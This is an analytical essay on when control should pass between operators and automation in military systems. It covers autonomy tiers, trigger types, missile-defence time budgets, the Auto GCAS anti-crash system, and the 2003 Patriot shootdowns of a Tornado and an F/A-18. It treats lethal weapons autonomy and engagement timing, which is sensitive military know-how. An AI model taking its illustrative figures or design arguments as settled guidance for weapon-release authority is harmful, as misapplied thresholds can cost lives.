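# When control should pass between people and AI in military operations: triggers based on threat tempo, cognitive load and mission phase

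## Autonomy tiers and what makes control pass between them

Some military command systems and weapons can run at several levels of autonomy, from advising an operator to acting alone, and the level can change during an operation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked since the 1980s what should trigger such a change. The question matters particularly to navies, because many are cutting crews while onboard sensors and computers give the remaining operators more to handle.

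Suppose an operator in a frigate's command centre has to decide whether each track (a detected aircraft, ship, missile or vehicle as the command system represents it) is friendly, neutral or hostile. She is keeping up with a dozen tracks, mostly airliners, when four fast ones appear at the edge of radar range, heading for the ship. The system can leave all sixteen tracks to her, take over some of them, or take over all of them. If it leaves them all to her, she may identify a missile too late. If it takes over all of them, it may label an airliner hostile when she no longer knows the situation well enough to notice.

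### Four tiers

An autonomy tier is one of a system's fixed divisions of authority between person and machine. At the advice tier, the machine offers its answer and the operator does the task. At the approval tier, the machine proposes an action, such as entering the label "hostile", and carries it out only if the operator agrees. At the veto tier, it acts unless she stops it in time. Under full machine control, it does the task without waiting for or alerting her. A change of tier for a given task, in either direction, is a transfer of control. A trigger is the measured condition that prompts a transfer or a proposal to transfer, and its threshold is the value at which it fires.

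Other schemes divide the scale differently. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski in the Netherlands, sets out four levels for a ship's command system. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons into three categories. The schemes line up roughly as follows, though the directive's categories apply only to choosing targets.

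| Tier | Level in de Greef and Arciszewski | Category of the Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | ADVICE and CONSENT | Semi-autonomous |
| Approval | No counterpart | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | VETO | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Full machine control | SYSTEM | Autonomous, without supervision |

The name of the Dutch CONSENT level is misleading. The operator still does the task and doesn't consent to anything, so the level belongs in the advice tier. In the Dutch design, the person and the machine both work on every track all the time and store their results separately, so the machine always has an answer ready. At ADVICE, the operator can look up that answer with a key press. At CONSENT, the machine compares the two sets of results and signals any difference. At VETO, the next level up, the machine takes over the task and alerts the operator to what it does. A ship that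 moves from CONSENT to VETO therefore skips the approval tier.

The Pentagon draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons between the approval and veto tiers. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset designed to let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Weapons in the approval tier count as semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, though the machine may find, identify and cue potential ones. An operator who clicks "yes" to every proposal within half a second probably satisfies that wording, but it is questionable whether she has selected the targets.

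Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even if a person can override it, as Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy*. His example is the close-in gun, such as Phalanx or Goalkeeper, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. The crew switches the gun on and sets limits, for instance on a target's speed. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches, including friendly aircraft. Because people watch it and can shut it off, it belongs to the veto tier, but it is also an autonomous weapon, built with 1970s methods and no AI.

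Schraagen notes that NATO's definition of autonomy differs on this point because it requires a system to function without outside intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 US definitions may already be out of date, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a news story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors, which would be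 a move towards the veto tier. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### A tier belongs to a task

None of these labels fits a whole ship, and often not even a whole weapon. A command team merges sensor readings into tracks, classifies each platform, identifies it as friend or foe, judges the threat, decides whether to engage, and keeps watching how the track behaves. Each of these tasks can have its own tier. The machine might classify every track under full machine control, identify them at the veto tier, and fire only when a person approves. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can automate tracking, identification and even the timing of a shot and remain semi-autonomous, provided an operator selects the target.

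De Greef and Arciszewski divide the work further, by track as well as by task, which gives the frigate considerably more options than automating none, some or all of it. The machine can identify the airliners while the operator identifies the four new tracks, and the system adjusts her workload by changing how many tracks she handles for each task.

Which tracks the machine should take also depends on why it is stepping in. De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish global aiding, which relieves an overloaded operator, from local aiding, which deals with a particular track that needs action now. In global aiding, the machine should take the work that the operator can give up with the least harm to her grasp of the situation, presumably the airliners. In local aiding, it would take one of the four fast tracks because she has missed it or keeps putting off a decision about it, even if she is not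 overloaded. A rule for taking over tracks should therefore specify which ones the machine takes in each case.

### Who changes the tier

The idea of moving work back and forth between people and automation goes back to W. B. Rouse, who in 1988 proposed "adaptive aiding", in which automation should step in only when a person's performance needs support. Later researchers, including Endsley and Kiris (1995), added a minimum workload. People with too little to do also lose track of events, so automation should return work to them when their workload is low.

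When the system itself changes the tier, researchers speak of adaptive automation. When the person changes it, they speak of adaptable automation.

The trouble with adaptive automation is that it can surprise operators. An operator who looks up from one track to find that the machine has taken over six others must first work out what has changed. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014), a review of the experiments for designers of nuclear control rooms, lists unpredictable mode changes among the risks. In one study it cites, operators' situation awareness dropped immediately after each shift in automation.

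Adaptable automation avoids the surprise but gives the operator the extra job of switching. De Greef and Arciszewski expect that an already overloaded operator would very likely neglect it. A supervisor could do the switching for her, but would probably need an independent measure of her workload, which brings back the problem of measurement.

Experiments on adaptable automation, in which operators decide what to automate, have had mixed results. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that Sauer, Nickel and Wastell compared it with three fixed levels of automation in a simulated process-control task. Adaptable automation gave the worst performance in every situation except when the automation failed, seemingly because people preferred lower levels than would have served them. Kidwell and colleagues found that people who did their own switching detected changes better and were more confident in their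 decisions than people whose system switched based on their performance, but their workload went up. Several other studies found gains when operators delegated predefined packages of work, as a supervisor does to a team, instead of raising or lowering a general level of automation. That seems the most promising form of adaptable automation, though these were laboratory tasks and a missile attack leaves less time for delegating.

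In a middle course, the system suggests a change of tier and the person decides. Kaber and Riley compared this with mandatory switching. Performance was better when the switch was mandatory, and people who could refuse did worse on a secondary task, which Kaber and Riley attributed to the effort of weighing each suggestion. A suggestion meant to relieve an overloaded operator therefore takes up some of her attention. Choosing the tier is itself a task, and it can be handled at the advice tier, the approval tier or any other.

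### Five families of trigger

De Greef and Arciszewski list five families of triggers. They take the list from Wilson and Russell (2007), who built on a division by Parasuraman and colleagues (1996).

- Critical events. A predefined incident that endangers the mission starts the transfer. At sea this is usually the crossing of some range: a track still unidentified at a set distance, or a missile that the crew has not yet engaged. Course and speed make such events partly predictable. The drawback, which de Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, point out, is that the method ignores how much capacity the operator has to spare. It can fire on someone who was about to deal with the track anyway.
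- Operator performance. Slower responses or more errors count as signs of overload. In the 2007 paper the system timed how long one Dutch warfare officer took to acknowledge its signals. The average was 32.9 seconds, the standard error 3 seconds, and the threshold their sum, 35.9 seconds. But a standard error describes how uncertain the average is, and single responses scatter much more widely, so an ordinary slow response can cross the line. In one scenario seven of 21 did. The method is also reactive, since help arrives after performance has dropped.
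- Physiology. Sensors follow the operator's heart rate or brain activity, which requires no action from her and gives a continuous reading. The body responds with a delay, however, and a person can keep performance up by trying harder, so the reading may show strain where she needs no help. Readings also differ between people, and in one person from day to day.
- Models of the operator. Software estimates the load from the situation: how many tracks there are, how many are unknown or suspect, how often attention has to switch. This is the family best suited to looking ahead, because the system can project each track's course and count those about to enter the operator's sector. The estimate is the same whether she is fresh or exhausted.
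- Hybrids. These combine the others so that the weakness of one measure matters less. De Greef and Arciszewski chose this route because signals to the operator were too few, and reaction times too scattered, for performance to serve alone. They joined performance measures to a model of task load and kept critical events as a separate mechanism.

Threat tempo, meaning how fast threats arrive and how little time each leaves for a decision, is a critical-event trigger. The performance, physiological and model-based methods are all ways of estimating cognitive load, the demand that current tasks place on an operator relative to what she can handle. A phase gate is a rule fixed before the mission that permits or forbids a tier in a given phase, area or period. It fits none of these categories because it measures neither the threat nor the operator.

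### Threshold, benefit and permission

Writers on the subject often merge three questions about a transfer of control: whether a measurement has crossed its threshold, whether the machine would do the task better, and whether the rules permit the change.

A workload threshold can show that an operator is overloaded, but not whether the machine would do better. Suppose an operator normally identifies 95 of 100 tracks correctly and overload has cut this to 80 (these numbers are invented). Transferring control helps if the machine would get 90 of the same tracks right, but does harm if the tracks are ambiguous and it would get only 70, however overloaded she is. Even that comparison is too simple, because mistaking an airliner for a missile is very different from mistaking a missile for an airliner, and a correct answer is useless if it arrives too late. Inagaki's theoretical work of 2000 used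 a probabilistic model to examine whether a person or a machine should have authority in a critical event.

Much of the experimental literature does not separate the benefit of automation from the benefit of switching at the right moment. Le Blanc and Oxstrand observe that most studies find an improvement from adaptive automation whatever the trigger, and that many of them compare it with fully manual work. Automation generally improves performance unless it fails, so this comparison shows that the machine was good at the task but gives little evidence about whether the switch was well timed. Comparing adaptive automation with automation that stays at one level is a better test. I would argue that the yoked control group used in some of the brain-activity studies is better still, because people in it got switches that did not depend on their own state. In those studies, switches that followed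 a person's own engagement improved performance. Le Blanc and Oxstrand still found no trigger that the research consistently favours.

Permission is independent of both. The Department of Defense requires combatant commanders to use weapons as they were approved, whether as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, and an operator's rising heart rate does not change that approval. Permission to use a tier is also not a reason to use it. A crew may have authority to run a gun at the veto tier all day and still do better to keep it at the approval tier while airliners are nearby.

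Suppose one of the four fast tracks on the frigate reaches the critical range unidentified. The trigger activates for that track only. Suppose also that the machine has proved reliable in tests at identifying this kind of aircraft, and that under the orders for this phase it may identify tracks on its own but may not fire without approval. The machine then identifies the track, but the operator still decides whether to engage, even if she is overloaded or the machine would decide faster.

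## Threat tempo: when there is too little time for a person to decide

On the frigate, the operator's authority to approve each shot is of little use if the missile arrives before she can use it. The ship's designers can calculate her time budget beforehand from the missile's speed, the range at which the radar will detect it and the performance of the ship's own weapons. This budget is the number of seconds left for a human decision after allowing for sensing, processing and the interceptor's flight.

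### The time budget

It is easiest to work backwards from the end of the engagement. The ship has to hit the missile before a last useful intercept point, such as the minimum range inside which its interceptor no longer works. The missile's flight from the point of detection to that point is all the time there is. The interceptor needs some of it to fly out, and the sensors and computers need some to form a track and calculate a shot. The person gets the rest:

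time budget = (detection range − last useful range) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time − processing time

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real ship or missile. A missile flies at 300 m/s and the radar detects it at 27 km, roughly the distance at which a radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect something flying at 5 metres. The interceptor's minimum range is 3 km, and the missile covers the 24 km in between in 80 seconds. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds and processing takes 5, the operator has 55 seconds to decide. If she needs 25 seconds per track, she can decide on two missiles that appear together, but three would take her 75 seconds, 20 more than she has.

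At 900 m/s the missile covers the same distance in just under 27 seconds. The interceptor and the computers still need 25 seconds, which leaves the operator less than 2 to decide. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide by a factor of more than thirty because the interceptor's flight time and the computers' processing time stay the same.

| Missile speed | Time to reach 3 km | Time budget | Simultaneous tracks at 25 s each |
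|---|---|---|---|
| 240 m/s | 100 s | 75 s | 3 |
| 300 m/s | 80 s | 55 s | 2 |
| 480 m/s | 50 s | 25 s | 1 |
| 900 m/s | 27 s | under 2 s | 0 |

A second operator would double the number of tracks that the ship can handle at 300 m/s. At 900 m/s she would make no difference, since neither of them could finish even one decision. (The rate at which tracks arrive also adds to cognitive load, which needs a measurement of its own.)

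Better equipment can give the operator more time, but perhaps not enough. If the interceptor took 5 seconds instead of 20, she would have about 17 seconds against the fast missile, which is still less than the 25 she needs. To give her 25 seconds with the 20-second interceptor, the ship would have to detect the missile at 48 km. A missile flying just above the waves is below the radar's horizon at that distance, so an aircraft or another ship would have to spot it first.

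With under 2 seconds, an operator can't assess a track, whether to approve a shot or to stop one. This rules out the approval tier, where the ship doesn't fire without her approval. At the veto tier the ship fires unless she stops it, so a veto with a 2-second window is in practice full machine control.

Any human decision about the fast missile must therefore come before the attack. Someone decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, in which sector, and against objects of what speed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift of this kind in the human role, from control to command. It draws on a military philosophy in which a commander states the intent, sets the acceptable risk and defines the outcome, and subordinates act on their own within those bounds. The paper recommends this approach for military robots generally. It suits defence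 against the fast missile well, but a gun can't interpret a commander's intent as a junior officer can, so the limits have to be things that its radar can measure.

### Which decision time to use

The 25 seconds in the example should be a high percentile of measured decision times, such as the 95th, the time within which people complete 95 out of 100 decisions. Decision times vary, as de Greef and Arciszewski found even for simple responses to signals, so the average would be too short for many decisions.

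Suppose the operator takes 15 seconds on average to decide, with a 95th percentile of 25 seconds. If she has exactly 15 seconds to decide about a missile, she will be late roughly four times in ten, assuming her times follow a lognormal distribution (a common shape for response times, with many moderate values and a few long ones). Her average is good enough for estimating how many tracks she will get through in a four-hour watch, because her quick decisions make up for her slow ones. It isn't good enough for missile defence, because deciding five seconds early about one missile doesn't protect the ship if she decides five seconds late about the next.

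The average also overstates how many tracks she can handle. With the same scatter in her decision times, she would overrun the 55 seconds available in about one three-missile raid in seven, even though three decisions at the average of 15 seconds take only 45 seconds.

Adding up percentiles errs in the other direction. Three decisions at 25 seconds each take 75 seconds, but three independent decisions are rarely all slow, so the 95th percentile of their total is only about 62 seconds. That is still more than 55, so the answer here remains two tracks. In practice, slow decisions probably come together, because an operator who is tired or faces an ambiguous raid will be slow on every track. Testers would do better to measure how long people take to handle two or three tracks at once than to multiply the time for one track.

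Timing should start when the track appears and stop when the operator has given the order, so that it includes the seconds before she notices the track. The Dutch system recorded how long an officer took to acknowledge a signal, which does not show how long a decision to engage would take.

If the designers use the 95th percentile, they accept that she will be late one time in twenty. Using the 99th would make her late less often, but the machine would take over many more decisions that she would have finished in time. No calculation can settle the choice, which depends on how the harm of a late human decision compares with the harm of a wrong machine decision. That comparison differs between an empty stretch of ocean and a strait full of airliners.

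### From seconds to range

De Greef and Arciszewski explain that in naval systems the time left for an action generally translates into a range from the ship or the unit it is protecting. A track that is still unidentified when it reaches the "identification safety range" sets off the trigger. The ship's weapons define several more boundaries. The most important is the minimum range, because the weapon is useless inside it.

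A trigger set at the minimum range would fire too late, because the interceptor still has to fly. For the 300 m/s missile in the example, processing and flight take 25 seconds, during which the missile covers 7.5 km, so the machine must start by the time the missile is 10.5 km away. The operator needs another 25 seconds, so she must start by 18 km. If she hasn't begun by then, the system should direct her attention to the missile. At 10.5 km the machine should act, if the rules allow it.

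For the 900 m/s missile, the same boundaries lie at 48 km and 25.5 km. If the ship kept the 18 km boundary, the alert would come less than 17 seconds before the missile reached the minimum range, but processing and flight alone take 25 seconds.

A fixed range is correct for only one closing speed. Designers who want a single range have to set it for the fastest threat they expect, so control passes to the machine needlessly early on slow tracks, including airliners. They can avoid this by calculating the time left for each track separately. The one advantage of a fixed range is that the crew can see it as a ring on the display and know when the machine is about to take control.

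Range triggers are a form of local aiding, so they hand one track to the machine and leave the other fifteen with the operator. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest that she may have let that track come too close because she was distracted by another event, had tunnel vision, or judged the track unimportant.

They recommend building these triggers as a safety net, with separate processes that check safety criteria, and expect them to fire only rarely. If a trigger fires several times in a watch, its range may be too long, or the operator may have been overloaded for some time and should have had help earlier. The triggers also depend on the track being what it seems, and an attacker can use decoys to fake a high tempo.

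### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has perhaps the clearest service record of any tempo trigger. The software takes the controls when a fighter aircraft is about to fly into the ground and hands them back once the aircraft is safe. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to this type of crash. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014.

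Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how the system works. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer fixes the aircraft's position by satellite and inertial navigation, builds a profile of the highest points ahead, and continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery. When that path is about to touch the profile, almost none of the time budget is left for the pilot, so the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g, and releases the controls.

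The designers deliberately set the collision avoidance system to act late. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles and recovered when they reached their own limit. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pilots then rated their anxiety so that the testers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The pilots did not want to have less than about 1.5 seconds of reaction time left. The designers set the automatic recovery to start with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, by which point any pilot who was able to pull up would normally have done so.

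The magazine gives the 1.5 seconds as time to impact. It probably means the time left to begin a recovery that would still clear the ground, since a fighter in a steep dive usually can't recover 1.5 seconds from impact. Lyons and colleagues define the "nuisance budget" that way, as the time between the point at which pilots stop regarding a takeover as premature and the point at which the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the terrain.

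Auto GCAS has three design principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. The six warning systems that preceded Auto GCAS on the F-16 often annoyed pilots by warning too early. Pilots ignored them or turned them off, and according to the programme's manager, the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A threshold with a larger safety margin in theory can protect fewer people if it leads them to disable the system.

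Warnings also failed when the pilot was unconscious, and no adjustment of the threshold could have fixed that. High g-forces can drain blood from a pilot's brain until he passes out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives averages of 12 seconds of incapacitation and then 15 seconds of recovery, so a pilot who passes out cannot respond to a warning for an average of 27 seconds. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness this way in an F-16 and survived.

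Published counts of aircraft saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. A company executive repeated that figure as a minimum when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The F-16 total seems not to have risen since 2022, though it isn't clear how often anyone updates it.

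Lockheed Martin benefits from a high count of pilots saved, but the counts are easier to believe because the computer takes over only when less than a second remains. Few pilots would have recovered by themselves that late. Some doubt remains in individual cases. For example, the first pilot saved was also pulling on the stick, and reached seven g, more than the five g the system uses.

Much less is known about nuisance activations. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the system made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in tests during 2010, and that its trajectory predictions and altitude buffers were later changed, partly to make nuisance activations less likely. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin appears to have published how often it activates needlessly in ordinary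 squadrons. The frequent claim that it can prevent 98 percent of these crashes rests on a design figure, which Lyons and colleagues describe in terms of historical accidents, rather than on a rate measured in service.

Too much trust is also a concern. Two arrows converge on the pilot's head-up display as a takeover approaches, so that the takeover doesn't come as a surprise, but a daring pilot could use them to judge exactly how much closer to the ground he can go before it happens.

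The F-22 uses a cruder trigger, starting the automatic pull-up at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. This has the same weakness as a fixed range at sea, because in a fast, steep dive the pull-up may start too late. Even a crude trigger can be much better than none, though, as this one has saved three aircraft if the Air Force's count is right.

Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers have had a system that only warns the pilot, but the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on them, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. This follows tests of an improved terrain warning on older Hornets, which Naval Aviation News (2026) describes as preparation for Auto GCAS. Calls for the system grew after a bad year for accidents that included a Growler crash near Mount Rainier in October 2024 that killed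 two people. When Aviation Week reported on the tests, the Navy had not released its investigation of that crash, so it was too early to say whether Auto GCAS would have prevented it.

Designers of weapon systems can follow Auto GCAS in setting a threshold, by measuring time instead of distance and testing when operators consider a takeover premature. But it is a poor precedent for letting a machine decide to fire. Its computer has a map of the terrain, while a weapon system has to identify targets that may be disguised as something else. A needless missile can destroy an airliner, whereas a needless pull-up only interrupts the pilot's mission for a few seconds. Auto GCAS can also wait until the last moment because the aircraft needs only one recovery, but a ship that waits that long to fire has no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

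### Imposed and chosen tempo

An operator may have only a few seconds per decision because a missile is approaching her ship or because her force has set a fast pace for working through a list of targets. The two situations might look the same to someone watching her screen, but her force can slow the pace only in the second. Her side may then strike 40 targets that day instead of 80, but if she takes longer over the missile, it hits the ship.

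People who argue that speed compels autonomy often treat the two as the same. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret a situation almost to zero, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. It adds that an adversary that removes the person could be faster by orders of magnitude, and that a review that once seemed prudent would then mean losing the contest.

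Its figures come from cyber defence. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the mean time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first observed attack on it fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who spends two days reviewing every patch is now typically too late. The argument works well for cyber defence because the attacker sets the tempo and the defender can usually undo a bad patch.

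The piece offers much less evidence about offensive strikes. It asserts that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States but gives no figures for weapons. Elsewhere it claims only that adversaries may be willing to remove the person from the decision. Its main example of failed human review is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. According to +972 Magazine and Local Call, lower-level operators were under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace and approved targets they could not meaningfully check. That pressure seems to have come from their own side, not from an incoming weapon.

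A force can relieve this kind of pressure by slowing down. A cursory review delays the strike without making it safer, and the piece recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope until a person can properly review its decisions. Otherwise, it argues, the military should admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and design the controls and accountability to match.

When there are too many targets to check, adding staff is an alternative to slowing down. If checking a target properly takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), 100 targets a day take about 33 hours of work, which five reviewers can do in a shift. But more staff can't help against the 900 m/s missile.

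*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships. It would exempt systems that destroy incoming munitions, because physics limits the time they have to respond. Trophy, for example, protects armoured vehicles from rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could also waive the rule when operations required it.

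The exemption draws the line in a sensible place, but the five-second figure is weakly supported. It comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. They need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the road, and that picture keeps improving until about seven. A driver can see most of what matters by looking at the road, but an officer with a recommended target has to judge whether a radio signal really came from the vessel in a satellite image. The group itself acknowledges that almost ten seconds was too short for the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado. Five seconds might prevent the most reflexive approvals, but it would not give anyone time to check the intelligence behind a target.

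A serious objection to all proposals for slowing down is that the adversary's speed limits the choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that its five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. It points out that US forces already operate with delays from slow data links, and it relies on the exemptions and waivers to address the remaining disadvantage.

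The strength of this reply depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within three minutes, so the enemy sets the deadline even though the force hunting the launcher is on the offensive. A warehouse will be in the same place tomorrow, however fast the enemy's computers are. An airfield is somewhere in between. It won't move, but aircraft keep taking off from it, and a commander can weigh the harm from each hour of delay against the risk of a mistake. Whether tempo is imposed or chosen therefore depends on what the force loses if the person takes longer, and on whether the enemy can cause that loss, so the distinction does not always match the one between defence and attack.

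A tempo trigger should count only deadlines set by outside events. If the software measured only the seconds available for each decision, a commander could move a targeting team from the approval tier to the veto tier by demanding more targets per hour. To prevent this, the system could require each deadline to be tied to a named event, such as a missile reaching minimum range or a launcher's expected departure. If nobody can name one, the team needs more reviewers or a shorter target list, and it should stay in its current tier.

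## Air defence systems that switch modes, and their accidents

The frigate's officers would have to decide before an attack whether to let the ship fire by itself. Crews of real air defence systems have faced that choice for decades. People set the mode on the American systems Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, and none appears to change it because an operator is overloaded.

### Who switches, and what the crew can still stop

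Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. The crew sets up if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, for tracks of a certain speed, height, heading and identity. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the system's modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the more manual modes, the ship fires only if a person acts. In the most automatic, Auto-Special, it fires at any track that matches an active statement unless the crew intervenes. The captain decides which statements to activate based on the expected threat, so a ship can fire at sea-skimming missiles unless the crew vetoes it but require the crew's approval to fire at anything else. The crew can deactivate a statement or turn a key that cuts the firing circuit.

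The Navy doesn't seem to have published how many seconds the crew has to do this. Americans for Responsible Innovation says supervisors of both Aegis and Patriot have a low single-digit number of seconds to step in, but gives no measurement. The actual time must depend on the target, as the time budget does, and on how the officers write the rule. If the ship fires as soon as a track matches, the operator may get only a second or two to object, even when the ship could still take a useful shot 55 seconds later.

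Patriot, the US Army's defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has two modes, which the crew selects with a switch. In semi-automatic mode (the approval tier), it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode (the veto tier), it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

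Operators have more time to veto an engagement if they can abort the interceptor in flight. If the frigate's interceptors allowed this, the operator facing the 900 m/s missile would have almost 22 seconds to stop a mistake instead of under 2, which is still less than the 25 she needs.

Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and the mode's rules can't handle ambiguous tracks reliably, so the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step. According to Hawley, the war left the Army with unwarranted trust in the mode. He also criticises it as mostly all or nothing, with few points at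 which an operator can influence an engagement.

Of the three systems, Phalanx gives its crew the least time to shut it off. Crews usually switch it to automatic fire because a missile attack is likely. The gun's range is only about a mile, and a missile flying at 300 m/s covers 1.5 km in five seconds. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released chaff (a cloud of metal strips) to decoy an incoming missile. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

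### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at the Patriot crew. The Patriot crew checked its IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

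The system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles in use around the world, and the aircraft met those criteria as it came in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The IFF check failed because of problems on both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The summary calls the battery "autonomous"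 for this reason; the word doesn't refer to the automatic mode. The summary doesn't state which engagement mode the battery was in. It says the crew launched the missile, which is consistent with the semi-automatic mode, but the mode remains uncertain because Hawley describes how units relied on the automatic mode.

The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, puts it at slightly less and adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, measures a longer interval, the three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports its five-second rule with a figure of less than ten seconds, but this doesn't fit the official account, in which the crew had far more than five seconds and still made the wrong decision.

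The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, though on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. If they had held fire a little longer, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

The false classification created the deadline. A battery has about a minute to respond to an anti-radiation missile, but it faces no such deadline with an aircraft coming in to land. A tempo trigger that calculates the time left from a wrong classification will therefore signal an emergency that doesn't exist.

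### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time to check each track again. A Patriot unit operating this way shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position and found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

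The tactical director had changed the tier without realising it. While the launchers were on standby, the battery could not fire without a further human action, so standby served as an improvised approval tier. His order to bring the launchers to ready moved the battery to the veto tier. The order sounded like an instruction to prepare, and he had either forgotten which mode the battery was in or never known.

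An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but that warning came 11 years before the accidents. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

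### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, immediately took away their authority to engage, even in self-defence. An Air Force controller had to authorise every shot. This made another friendly shootdown much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at Patriot units, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

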